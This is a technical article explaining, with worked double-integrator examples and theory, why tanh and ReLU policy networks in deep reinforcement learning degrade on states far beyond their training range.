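# Why deep reinforcement-learning control policies degrade on states outside their training range

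## Policy networks, training ranges and how degradation is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system and receives a numerical reward after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the controller is a neural network. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to make a four-legged robot walk and a robotic hand manipulate objects (*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, 2018).

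Deep reinforcement-learning controllers often perform well in situations they encountered in training and worse in others. A simple case to study is a system that starts farther from its target than it ever did in training. A network that brings a mass to rest from 4 metres away may, from 40, brake too late and overshoot the target, or never reach it. In *Analyzing Generalization in Policy Networks*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023) observed this with four training algorithms and attributed it to the network's structure rather than to the algorithms. If they are right, the problem affects policy networks in general, and a better algorithm won't fix it. One control task is limited evidence for such a broad claim, and testing the claim requires defining some terms.

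### The control loop

A policy network is a function from states to actions. The state is a short list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the action is what the motor or other actuator does next. The physics of the system then produces a new state, which goes back into the network. This closed loop repeats many times a second. The network's weights stay fixed after training. It does not plan a whole trajectory in advance, so any behavior that looks planned comes from applying the same function repeatedly.

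The running example is the double integrator, a mass on a line without friction, or, in the words of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Underactuated Robotics Problem Set 2* (2009), a "unit mass brick on ice". Its position $p$ changes at the rate of its velocity $v$, and its velocity changes at the rate of the action $a$:

$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad -5 \le a \le 5.$$

The limit of 5 is the one Zhang and colleagues use. The task is to bring the mass to rest at the origin, so the state is $s = (p, v)$ and the target is $(0, 0)$. Suppose the mass is at rest at $p = -10$ and the network outputs $a = 5$. A tenth of a second later the state is $(-9.975,\ 0.5)$, and the network must output a new value of $a$.

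The state norm, $\sqrt{p^2 + v^2}$, is the distance of the state from the target. It depends on the units, since a velocity in centimetres per second would far outweigh a position in metres. Norms can therefore be compared only when they use the same units.

The training range is the set of states that the policy met while it was learning. In the MathWorks tutorial *Train DDPG Agent to Control Double Integrator System*, the mass starts each trial at a position between −4 and 4, but the training range also includes the velocities it reaches. With an acceleration limit of 5, the quickest trip from rest at distance 4 reaches a top speed of about 4.5, and the state norm never exceeds 4.9. The quickest trip from distance 40 reaches a speed of 14. When that mass comes within 4 units of the target, a familiar position, it is still moving at 6.3. A far start therefore takes the policy outside its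 training range for nearly the whole journey, although clumsy early attempts in training may have widened the range somewhat.

### What the network computes

The usual policy network is a multilayer perceptron, a chain of layers in which each layer applies the same two operations to the output of the one before:

$$z^i = \sigma(W^i z^{i-1} + b^i), \qquad z^0 = s.$$

Here $W^i$ is a matrix of weights, $b^i$ is a vector of constants called biases, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, a fixed curve applied to each number separately. Each number in $z^i$ is the output of one neuron, and the weighted sum that goes into $\sigma$ is that neuron's pre-activation. Zhang and colleagues mostly study a version without biases, $z^i = \tanh(W^i z^{i-1})$, in which a state of zero always gives an action of zero, which suits a task whose target is the origin.

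The two activation functions that matter most are the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

| Pre-activation | tanh | Slope of tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 3 |
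| 4 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 4 |

The tanh curve is nearly flat by a pre-activation of 3, so larger inputs hardly change the output, a condition called saturation. For example, a tanh neuron that multiplies position by 0.3 and ignores velocity outputs 0.54 at 2 units from the target and 0.83 at 4 units. At 10 and 20 units it outputs 0.995 and 0.99999, so later layers receive almost the same value from it for both positions. A ReLU neuron with the same weight would output 3 and 6. ReLU never flattens for positive inputs, which makes it a natural comparison for testing whether tanh causes the degradation.

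Saturation can also occur at the output. Most policy networks for bounded actuators end in output squashing, a final tanh multiplied by the actuator limit. Here $a = 5\tanh(\cdot)$, so the network cannot output more than the motor can deliver. According to *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), the most common way to pick actions in continuous control is to sample from a Gaussian distribution and squash the result with tanh. Saturation at this last step isn't necessarily a fault, because full force is often the correct action far from the target. Whether the policy stops applying full force at the right time depends on whether the earlier layers still carry information about the mass's distance from the target and its speed.

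Much of the concern about saturation in the literature is about its effect on learning. Training algorithms adjust weights in proportion to the slope of the activation, so learning slows where the curve is flat. In the flight controllers of *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025), the slope fell to 0.001 or less for stretches of training, which slowed the policy updates. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a related problem. Once the output tanh is saturated, the random noise meant to make the policy try new actions has almost no effect, and clipping the pre-activation before the tanh helps. A network could avoid both problems in training and still saturate later, when the system starts ten times farther out.

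### Four algorithms, one kind of network

Four algorithms recur in this field. Each uses a different method to seek a high return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted.

- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows a given action in a given state, and adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly.
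- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) has the same aim, but Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that DDPG's critic overrates actions, so they take the lower of two critics' estimates and update the policy once for every two critic updates.
- SAC (soft actor-critic), the algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, maximises the return plus a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the choice of action, which keeps the policy exploring.
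- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, clip its objective so that there is nothing to gain from changing an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one round.

All four algorithms can train the same network, but their inventors did not all use the same one. Lillicrap and colleagues used ReLU in two hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, with a final tanh, and Fujimoto and colleagues used the same sizes in their own version of DDPG. Schulman and colleagues used tanh in two hidden layers of 64 neurons and treated the output, without a final tanh, as the mean of a Gaussian. Comparing DDPG with PPO in these original forms therefore also compares ReLU with tanh and a large network with a small one, so an experimenter has to hold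 the network fixed to isolate the effect of the algorithm.

There is a reason to suspect in advance that the algorithm might not matter much far from the target. Here is the DDPG update, where $\mu(s)$ is the network's action, $\theta$ its weights and $Q$ the critic's estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\ \nabla_\theta\, \mu(s)\right].$$

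The subscript indicates that the average is over $\rho$, the distribution of states that the system visited in training. The other three algorithms also average over visited states, so a state at $p = 40$ that never occurred in training contributes nothing. The network still outputs an action there, but that action results from weights fitted to other states, and the form of the network limits what it can be. The algorithm can still influence the action, because different algorithms may produce different weights, so this argument gives only a reason for suspicion.

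### Larger states, new directions and changed physics

"The policy fails outside its training conditions" can mean three things that people easily confuse. It helps to write the state as $s = l\,d$, a length $l$ times a direction $d$, as Zhang and colleagues do.

A state can have a direction seen in training but a larger norm $l$ than any training state. An example is a mass at rest at $p = -40$ when the training range ended at $p = -4$.

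A state can also have an ordinary norm but lie in an unfamiliar direction. Suppose that training always started from rest and the policy soon learned not to overshoot, so the mass nearly always moved towards the target. If a shove then leaves the mass at $p = 2$ and moving away from the target at speed 3, the norm is only 3.6, well inside the usual values, but the policy has little experience of that combination of position and velocity.

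Finally, the physics can change while the states stay within the training range. If the mass doubles, the same motor force produces half the acceleration. The network still outputs the same action for each state, but that action is now wrong because it leads to a different next state.

Zhang and colleagues set out to explain the larger-norm case, and evidence about the other two doesn't bear on it directly. For example, domain randomisation, a popular remedy, trains the policy on many random variants of its environment. If the variants differ only in mass or friction, the policy becomes more tolerant of changed physics but is still never trained from a start at 40. Zhang and colleagues open with an agent that finds its way in a 32 by 32 environment and may fail in a 64 by 64 one. This example isolates the norm less cleanly than their later experiments do, because a bigger map means bigger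 distances but can also mean arrangements of obstacles that were absent from training. The double integrator has no obstacles, and its norm can grow while the physics stays the same.

Even so, the separation between norm and direction holds better for single states than for whole trajectories. A policy that overshoots badly after starting far away may come to rest in an unfamiliar place, or pass through ordinary distances at unusual velocities. The state is then unfamiliar because of its direction, although the problem began with its norm.

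### Extra cost over the optimum

Even under a perfect controller, the return falls as the system starts farther from the target, so a plot of return against starting distance does not by itself measure degradation. With the acceleration limited to 5, no controller can bring the mass from rest at distance $D$ to rest at the target in less than $2\sqrt{D/5}$ seconds, which is 2.8 seconds from 10 units and 5.7 seconds from 40. If the reward at each moment is minus the distance to the target, the best achievable total, before any discounting, is eight times worse from 40 units than from 10, because the distances are four times as large and the journey takes twice as long.

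The better measure is the extra cost over the best achievable from the same start. Write $J_\pi(s_0)$ for the cost that policy $\pi$ incurs from starting state $s_0$, and $J^*(s_0)$ for the lowest cost that any controller could incur from there. The relative extra cost is

$$\frac{J_\pi(s_0) - J^*(s_0)}{J^*(s_0)}.$$

Suppose a network takes 4 seconds from 10 units away and 8 seconds from 40. The optimal time also doubles, so the network takes 41 per cent longer than the optimum in both cases. It was mediocre to begin with and hasn't degraded. It would have degraded if it took 12 seconds from 40 units, which is 112 per cent longer than the optimum.

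The double integrator is useful in large part because its $J^*$ can be computed, while for most systems nobody knows $J^*$. *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* (2019) derives the minimum-time control from any state to the origin. For other costs, a computer can approximate $J^*$ numerically on a grid of states, as students do in the MIT problem set.

Many published scores are less informative. Lillicrap and colleagues scale theirs so that random actions score 0 and a planner with full knowledge of the simulated physics scores 1. In their "cart" task, which is almost the running example, a simple mass has to come to rest at 0 from random positions and velocities. DDPG averaged 0.938 on it over five runs, and the best run scored 1.336. Scores above 1 are possible because the planner, which looked at most 0.6 seconds ahead, was not optimal. Each score is also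 an average over starts from the same distribution as in training, so it doesn't measure performance from starts farther out.

The extra cost has to be calculated with the same cost function for the policy and the optimum, and that function should resemble what training rewarded. A policy that learned to maximise discounted reward will usually look somewhat slow against a minimum-time optimum, even at 4 units, so it is more informative to measure how the extra cost grows between familiar and unfamiliar starts. A policy that never arrives has an infinite arrival time, which makes any average infinite, so failures need to be counted separately or the cost measured over a fixed period.

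### One wrong action, or many

The extra cost is measured over a whole trajectory, so it doesn't show which actions caused it. Comparing the network's action with the optimal one at each state measures the error in individual actions, and the two measures can give very different results.

Suppose a policy starts 40 units from the target and uses an acceleration of 4.9 throughout, where 5 would be best, and times its braking to match. Nearly every action is slightly wrong, but the mass arrives only 1 per cent late. A second policy makes just one mistake, which is to start braking a tenth of a second late. Its actions are wrong for less than 2 per cent of the journey, but the mass is moving at about 14 units per second when it should start braking, and it runs 2.9 units past the target even with full braking from then on.

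If the network handles a start from 2.9 units well, it then brings the mass back, and the mistake adds a second or two to the return. Feedback often corrects errors this way. But the overshoot may also carry the mass to a state where the network errs again. If each error leads to a state with a worse one, the mass can end up farther away than it started. A network can fail this way even when nearly all its actions are correct, if the few wrong ones occur in states that the trajectories pass through.

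## Theory: what a tanh network computes as the state grows

A network's errors far from the target depend on the actions its formula gives there. For a tanh network, much of this can be worked out with algebra alone, whatever algorithm produced the weights. Zhang and colleagues derive the action that the network approaches as the state norm grows without limit, and they use the result to explain overshoot at ordinary distances. The derivation is sound, but applying it to a start at 40 units also requires knowing the distance at which the neurons saturate, which can't be found from the limit.

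### The sign-pattern limit

Write the state as $s = l\,d$ again, with length $l$ and direction $d$, and let $w_i$ be the weight vector of the $i$-th neuron in the first layer. Without a bias, the neuron's pre-activation is $l\,(w_i \cdot d)$. Along a fixed direction it grows in proportion to the distance, and the tanh takes it to one of three values:

$$\phi_i(d) = \lim_{l\to\infty} \tanh(l\, w_i \cdot d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_i\cdot d > 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } w_i \cdot d = 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } w_i \cdot d < 0. \end{cases}$$

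Far from the target, then, the first layer turns the state into the sign pattern $\phi(d)$, a list of ones and minus ones, with a zero in the rare case that $d$ is exactly perpendicular to a weight vector.

Only the first layer ever receives a number that grows with $l$. Every later layer receives numbers between −1 and 1, however far away the mass is. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) uses this fact to stabilise training: it places a tanh on the first layer alone, because bounded outputs there also limit what the deeper layers receive. In the networks of Zhang and colleagues the later layers are continuous functions, so the limit passes straight through them:

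$$\bar a(d) = \lim_{l\to\infty} a(l\,d) = 5\tanh(\dots\tanh(W^2\phi(d))\dots).$$

This limiting value, the far-field action, depends only on the direction of the state, not on its length $l$. For example, the states $(40, -10)$ and $(400, -100)$ have the same direction and so the same far-field action, although the mass needs 10 units to stop in the first state and has 40, while it needs 1,000 in the second and has 400.

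The result predates its use in control. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) studied why networks fail to continue a sine wave beyond their data. They proved that a tanh network of any fixed depth and width tends to a constant along every ray, and that the constant depends only on the ray's direction. Their proof has a small gap because it assumes every pre-activation grows without limit, which is false along a ray perpendicular to a neuron's weight vector. The theorem still holds, because that neuron's output is constant along the ray.

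They also fitted networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to four functions ($x$, $\tanh x$, $\sin x$ and $x^2$), using data between −5 and 5 with a gap in the middle. Outside the data, the tanh networks levelled off towards a constant, which is correct only for $\tanh x$. This was ordinary curve fitting, with no rewards or critic, so reinforcement learning can't be the cause of the flattening.

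### Division lines and division strips

The sign pattern changes only where some $w_i \cdot d$ passes through zero. For each neuron, the states with $w_i \cdot s = 0$ form a line through the origin, perpendicular to $w_i$, which Zhang and colleagues call a division line. If the first layer has $n$ neurons and no two weight vectors are parallel, the $n$ lines cut the plane into $2n$ sectors. The far-field action is constant within each sector. Crossing from one sector to the next flips exactly one entry of the sign pattern.

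A real network is continuous, so its action can't jump at a line. Let $x$ be the perpendicular distance from the state to the division line, positive on the side that $w_i$ points to. Then $w_i \cdot s = |w_i|\,x$, and the neuron's output is

$$\delta_i = \tanh(|w_i|\,x)$$

at every distance from the origin. The output runs from −1 to 1 across a band around the line, the division strip. Where the strip ends is a matter of convention. If a neuron counts as saturated once its pre-activation reaches 3, the strip extends $h = 3/|w_i|$ to each side. A weight vector of length 1 gives 3 units on each side, both near the target and a thousand units away.

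The strip keeps its width while the circle of states at norm $l$ gets longer, so it covers a shrinking share of the directions:

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{h}{l} \approx \frac{2h}{\pi l} \quad \text{for } l \gg h.$$

With $h = 3$, a neuron is unsaturated in 54 per cent of directions at norm 4, in 19 per cent at norm 10 and in 5 per cent at norm 40. The share falls as $1/l$ but never reaches zero, so at any distance the action lies between the two sector values in directions close enough to the line. A controlled mass passes through these directions whenever it crosses from one sector to the other.

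All the strips pass through the origin, so near the target they overlap and several neurons are unsaturated at once. Two strips of half-width $h$ whose lines meet at an angle $\theta$ overlap out to a distance of $h/\sin(\theta/2)$ from the origin. For $h = 3$, that distance is 11.6 units when the lines are 30 degrees apart and 115 units when they are 3 degrees apart. In the sector between two lines that close, the network therefore reaches its far-field action only very far from the origin. Zhang and colleagues explain a blurred, fan-shaped boundary in one of their trained networks by this kind of overlap.

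Most lines may hardly affect the action. To measure how much a line matters, take the sign pattern next to it, replace the $i$-th entry by $\delta$, and call the resulting action $\bar\psi_i(\delta)$. The significance of the line is the jump in the far-field action across it:

$$\rho_i = |\bar\psi_i(1) - \bar\psi_i(-1)|.$$

With an actuator limit of 5, the significance is at most 10. A line of high significance often acts as a switching boundary, but a line can have either property without the other. If the action goes from 0.5 to 4.9 across a line, the significance is 4.4, yet the controller doesn't switch from accelerating to braking. An action that goes from −0.1 to 0.1 does switch, with a significance of only 0.2. A significance above 5 always means a switch, because two actions within the limits can't differ by more than 5 unless their signs differ.

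### A network small enough to work by hand

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the theory with a network that they built by hand, with two hidden layers of two neurons each:

$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & \sqrt3/2 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 2 & 1/2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^3 = (-1,\ -1).$$

Write $u = p/2 + (\sqrt3/2)\,v$ for the first neuron's pre-activation. The second neuron's is just the velocity $v$. The whole policy is then

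$$a = 5\tanh\!\big[-\tanh(2\tanh u - \tanh v) - \tanh(2\tanh u + \tfrac12\tanh v)\big].$$

Each first-layer weight vector has length 1, so each strip extends 3 units to either side of its division line. The first neuron's division line is $u = 0$, or $v = -0.577\,p$. The second neuron's is $v = 0$, the position axis. The two lines meet at 30 degrees and divide the plane into two sectors of 150 degrees and two of 30 degrees.

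Replacing $\tanh u$ and $\tanh v$ with a sector's signs gives the far-field action in that sector. For the pattern $(1, 1)$, the second layer receives $2 - 1 = 1$ and $2 + \tfrac12 = 2.5$, and outputs 0.762 and 0.987. These add up to 1.748, so the action is $5\tanh(-1.748) = -4.706$. The other three sectors work the same way.

| Sign pattern | Sector | Second layer receives | Second layer outputs | Far-field action |
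|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 150° | 1, 2.5 | 0.762, 0.987 | −4.706 |
| (1, −1) | 30° | 3, 1.5 | 0.995, 0.905 | −4.781 |
| (−1, −1) | 150° | −1, −2.5 | −0.762, −0.987 | 4.706 |
| (−1, 1) | 30° | −3, −1.5 | −0.995, −0.905 | 4.781 |

Crossing the line $u = 0$ takes the action from −4.78 to 4.71 on one half of the line and from −4.71 to 4.78 on the other. The line's significance is 9.49 out of a possible 10. Crossing $v = 0$ changes the action by 0.075, which Zhang and colleagues report as a fluctuation of about 0.07. Far from the target, the policy essentially pushes left with nearly full force if $p + 1.73\,v$ is positive and right if it is negative.

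The difference comes from the second layer's weights. The first neuron enters both second-layer neurons with a weight of 2, so when it flips, both pre-activations move by 4 in the same direction and both outputs change sign. The second neuron enters with weights of −1 and ½, so its two effects have opposite signs and partly cancel in the sum, which changes only from 1.748 to 1.900. The final tanh is nearly flat in that range and reduces the change from 0.152 to 0.015, which becomes 0.075 after multiplication by 5.

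The exact switching boundary of this network is easy to find. The action is zero when the two second-layer outputs cancel, which requires $2\tanh u - \tanh v = -(2\tanh u + \tfrac12 \tanh v)$, or

$$\tanh u = \tfrac18 \tanh v.$$

Close to the origin, tanh is nearly the identity, so the boundary is approximately $u = v/8$, a line of slope −0.675. Far from the origin, $\tanh v$ approaches 1 or −1 and $u$ approaches 0.126 or −0.126, so the boundary runs parallel to the division line, with slope −0.577, and 0.126 units to one side of it. The boundary bends between these two regions and is practically straight from about $p = 5$, $v = -3$ outwards. This formula has all the behavior that Zhang and colleagues claim, with a boundary that is curved near the target and straightens as the neurons saturate.

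How quickly the action settles depends on the direction of the state. For example, the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, where the mass is to the right of the target and moving towards it, is only 7 degrees from the division line $u = 0$.

| State norm | First neuron | Second neuron | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.12 | −0.54 | 0.88 |
| 5 | −0.54 | −0.995 | 3.79 |
| 10 | −0.83 | −1.00 | 4.57 |
| 20 | −0.98 | −1.00 | 4.70 |
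| 40 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 4.71 |

The velocity neuron saturates by norm 5. The other neuron reaches a pre-activation of 3 only after about 25 units, because the state moves away from the neuron's division line slowly.

In this network the far-field policy resembles bang-bang control, always close to full force in one direction or the other. Zhang and colleagues associate this with saturation, but saturation in the first layer isn't enough to produce it, because the force far from the target also depends on the later weights. If the output weights were −0.1 instead of −1, the same neurons would saturate at the same distances and the division lines would stay in place, but the four far-field actions would be about ±0.87 and ±0.94.

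### Biases

The derivation so far assumes a network without biases. Zhang and colleagues chose this form because earlier work had found it more efficient at reaching stable control. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a policy to control an elastic beam, uses a more typical network, with two tanh layers and a bias vector in every layer, including the output.

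In the first layer, a bias $b_i$ changes the pre-activation to $l\,(w_i\cdot d) + b_i$. Only the first term grows with $l$, so the limit is still the sign of $w_i \cdot d$. The bias moves the line on which the neuron changes sign a distance of $|b_i|/|w_i|$ from the origin, without turning it. With a bias of 2, the velocity neuron above would change sign at $v = -2$ instead of $v = 0$, which is a large shift for a mass 4 units away. At 400 units, the same shift is an angle of only 0.3 degrees. The bias changes the limit only in directions exactly perpendicular to $w_i$, where the neuron outputs $\tanh b_i$ instead of 0.

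Biases in later layers still matter as the state grows, because they are added to values that have stopped growing. They change the actions inside the sectors but don't move the sector edges. With a bias of 1 before the final tanh, the hand-built network's far-field actions of −4.71 and 4.71 become −3.17 and 4.96, so the policy is no longer symmetric between left and right. With a bias of 2, all four actions are positive, from 0.50 to just under 5. The network then has no switching boundary far from the target and pushes every distant mass to the right, so a mass far to the right never returns. Tanh networks therefore have straight sector edges in general, but the action doesn't always switch usefully between sectors.

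Zhang and colleagues also plotted the actions of networks with biases. They again saw straight lines, but reported that it is uncertain whether these lines are perpendicular to the weight vectors. Those networks also used ReLU instead of tanh, so the plots can't separate the effect of the biases from the effect of the activation. For a tanh network with biases, the limit shows that the sector edges are perpendicular to the first-layer weight vectors, apart from a sideways shift that stays the same size at every distance.

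### Parallel weight vectors

The other assumption, which Zhang and colleagues make for simplicity, is that no two weight vectors are parallel. If several are parallel and there are no biases, their division lines coincide. Crossing the shared line flips several entries of the sign pattern at once, so the significance applies to the group as a whole, and there are fewer sectors, with larger jumps between them. Weight vectors of different lengths give strips of different widths around the shared line, which stays straight, so the action changes partly close to the line and partly farther out.

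Near-parallel weights may well be common. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes a tanh network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, fitted to $\tanh x$ on inputs between −15 and 15. By the end of training, the vectors formed by each neuron's weight and bias had gathered around a pair of opposite directions, more tightly when the initial weights were smaller. This is only a hint about policy networks, because the target was a single tanh curve and the network had a single input, so direction could only be defined by including the bias.

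In the extreme case, if every first-layer weight vector in a policy network lay along one line and there were no biases, the action would depend on a single weighted sum of position and velocity. The switching boundary would then be straight even inside the training range, so saturation would not be what made it straight farther out. A straight boundary far outside the training range is therefore weak evidence of degradation unless the same network's boundary is curved inside that range.

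### The saturation scale and the training range

Everything above concerns what happens eventually. The practical question is whether "eventually" means 5 units or 5,000, and the answer depends on the weights. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, use the bound $|\tanh z - \operatorname{sgn} z| \le 2e^{-2|z|}$ to study networks with one input. Applied to a neuron in the present setting, it gives

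$$|\tanh(l\,w_i\cdot d) - \phi_i(d)| \le 2e^{-2\,l\,|w_i\cdot d|}.$$

As the state's norm grows, the neuron's output approaches its limit exponentially, at a rate that depends on the length of the neuron's weight vector and the angle between that vector and the state. In the hand-built example at norm 10, the slow neuron's output is 0.17 from its limit, and the bound on this distance is 0.18.

Dakhmouche and Gorji also state, informally, that a tanh network converges exponentially to a constant as it approaches the border of the training domain. Their proof doesn't support this. It shows that the gap shrinks at least as fast as $Ce^{-\kappa x}$ when the input $x$ grows, with $C$ and $\kappa$ set by the weights and biases. The border $b$ comes in only at the last step, by rewriting the same quantity as

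$$Ce^{-\kappa x} = (Ce^{-\kappa b})\,e^{-\kappa (x-b)}.$$

The proof would work with any number in place of $b$. It doesn't use the training data, so it can't show that the network flattens at the edge of that data in particular.

If every entry of $W^1$ in the hand-built network is divided by 10, the action at $s$ becomes what the action at $s/10$ was before. The division lines and the four far-field actions stay the same, but every strip is ten times wider, and the boundary straightens at a norm of about 58 instead of 5.8. The two networks therefore have the same limit at infinity, but when the state starts 40 units from the target, the original follows its far-field rule from the outset, while the rescaled one is in its curved region for most of the journey.

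Neurons can also saturate within the training range. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) reports that tanh neurons saturate during reinforcement learning. A saturated neuron's output no longer varies, so its outgoing weights only add constants to the next layer, and the paper describes them as hidden biases. A first-layer neuron with a weight vector of length 3 is saturated for every state more than 1 unit from its division line, and those states make up most of a training range that ends at 4. Saturation is therefore normal on states the network handles well, so finding saturated neurons at 40 units doesn't by itself explain a failure there.

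Still, there is some reason to expect a loose match. A neuron whose strip is much wider than the training range is nearly linear there and adds little curvature, while a neuron with a very narrow strip adds nearly a step. If training produces a boundary that curves smoothly over 4 units, neurons with strips a few units wide are the most obvious way to make it. In one network that Zhang and colleagues trained, the most significant neuron has a weight vector of (0.38, 0.31), with a length of 0.49, so its strip extends 6 units to each side. That is the right order of magnitude for their explanation, but it is only one neuron, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a match in other networks.

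Preprocessing can tie the strips more firmly to the training data. The robot controllers in *Sim and Real* (2021) rescale each input to mean zero and standard deviation one, using all the observations met so far in training, and then clip it to between −5 and 5. Their hidden layers use ReLU, but if such a network had a tanh first layer, its strips would widen in proportion to the spread of the training data. Once an input is more than five standard deviations from its mean, moving farther out does not change the clipped number the network receives, so the network's output stops responding to that input even without tanh neurons.

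Width also matters, because a realistic first layer has dozens of neurons that saturate at different distances in any given direction. For example, if 64 neurons have weight vectors of length 1 and evenly spread division lines, about 35 are unsaturated at norm 4 in a typical direction, and about 3 at norm 40. The far-field description therefore becomes more accurate gradually between those distances, and its accuracy at norm 40 depends on how much the remaining 3 neurons affect the output.

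### Curved boundaries on a bounded region

For any finite distance, whether 40 units or 400, a large enough tanh network can in principle keep the curved boundary nearly right out to that distance. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) reviews the classical theorems of Cybenko, Hornik and others, which show that a network with a single hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as accurately as desired. An ideal policy that jumps from −5 to 5 isn't continuous, but a steep continuous function can approximate it and can switch along any curve.

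The guarantee fails on the whole plane. In *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, van Nuland (2023) identifies exactly which functions networks with sigmoid-shaped activations such as tanh can approximate with one error bound for all inputs. For networks with two or more hidden layers, these are the functions that sums of products of the form $\tanh(a_1\cdot x)\tanh(a_2\cdot x)\cdots$ can approximate in this sense. At a large enough scale, these functions form the same pie-chart pattern of wedges as the sign limit.

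Depth affects which combinations of actions a network can assign to the wedges. One example is a function that is 1 in one quadrant of the plane and 0 in the other three, with smooth transitions. Van Nuland shows that every network with one hidden layer and a linear output differs from this function by at least ¼ at some point, while networks with two hidden layers can approximate it as closely as desired. With one hidden layer, the far-field values in opposite directions must add up to the same constant for almost every direction, but this function's values add up to 1 for some pairs of opposite directions and 0 for others. A second layer removes this restriction, but the edges of the wedges remain straight.

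On the double integrator, a tanh network is wrong by nearly 5 or more at some state far enough out, whatever its width, depth or biases. A mass moving right at speed $v$ needs $v^2/10$ units to stop, so the minimum-time policy switches on the curve $p = -v^2/10$. Two paths can be drawn outwards along this curve, one always 1 unit to its left and the other 1 unit to its right. Along both paths, $v$ grows without limit and $p$ falls faster than $v$ grows, so each first-layer pre-activation ends up with the same sign on both and the network's action tends to the same value. The correct action is 5 on the left path and −5 on the right, so that value is wrong by at least 5 on one of them.

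That distance depends on the network's size and weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that no single width suffices for every target function, and that proving a suitable network exists doesn't establish how many neurons a given accuracy requires. Even a network large enough to represent the correct boundary out to 40 units won't be fitted to it beyond 5 if the training states stop there.

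## Theory: how networks with other activations extrapolate

Replacing tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, does not prevent the switching boundary from being straight far from the target. Without biases, a ReLU network's boundary is straight at every distance. A tanh network's boundary straightens because its neurons saturate, but the ReLU case shows that saturation in the hidden layers is not necessary for the effect.

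### Positive homogeneity

Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and a weighted sum has the same property. A ReLU network without biases only alternates these two operations. If $f(s)$ is its output before any squashing, then

$$f(l\,s) = l\,f(s) \quad \text{for every } l > 0.$$

This property is called positive homogeneity of degree one. It implies that if $f$ is zero at one state, it is zero along the ray from the origin through that state. The switching boundary therefore consists of rays, both near the target and far from it.

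A network with four hidden neurons is enough to show this:

$$f(p,v) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-p) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-v).$$

The expression simplifies to $-p - 2v$, so the boundary is the line $v = -p/2$. Changing the weight on $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ from −2 to −3 moves the half of the boundary with positive velocity to $v = -p/3$ and leaves the other half in place. The boundary can bend only at the origin.

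The boundary in this example isn't perpendicular to any neuron's weight vector, because all four weight vectors lie along the axes. This settles a point Zhang and colleagues left open when they plotted ReLU networks with biases and saw straight lines. In a tanh network the far boundary runs along a division line, but in a ReLU network it can run through the middle of a sector, at an angle that depends on all the layers.

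Adding depth to a bias-free ReLU network doesn't let its output curve along a ray from the origin. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves that such a network with one input, however deep, computes two straight pieces that meet at zero. With two inputs, the same is true along any line through the origin. The output can still vary freely with direction. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (2023) shows that two hidden layers are enough to approximate any continuous positively homogeneous function, so training can place the rays at any angle.

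A bias-free ReLU network therefore can't reproduce the curved minimum-time boundary even inside the training range, whereas a tanh network can.

### Biases and smooth activations

Most ReLU policies do have biases. Write $f_b$ for the output of a network with biases $b$. Taking the factor $l$ out of one layer after another gives

$$f_b(l\,s) = l\,f_{b/l}(s).$$

Multiplying the state by ten has the same effect as dividing every bias by ten and multiplying the output by ten. As $l$ grows, the biases have less effect and the network approaches its bias-free version.

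A finite ReLU network divides the plane into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) restates a lemma showing that a state moving outwards along a ray eventually enters one region and stays there. Beyond that point the boundary is exactly straight and runs parallel to a ray of the bias-free network, at a constant distance from it.

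Biases harm extrapolation less in a ReLU network than in a tanh network, where a large output bias can remove the far switching boundary. As the state grows, the ReLU network's weighted sums outgrow every bias, except in directions where the bias-free output is exactly zero.

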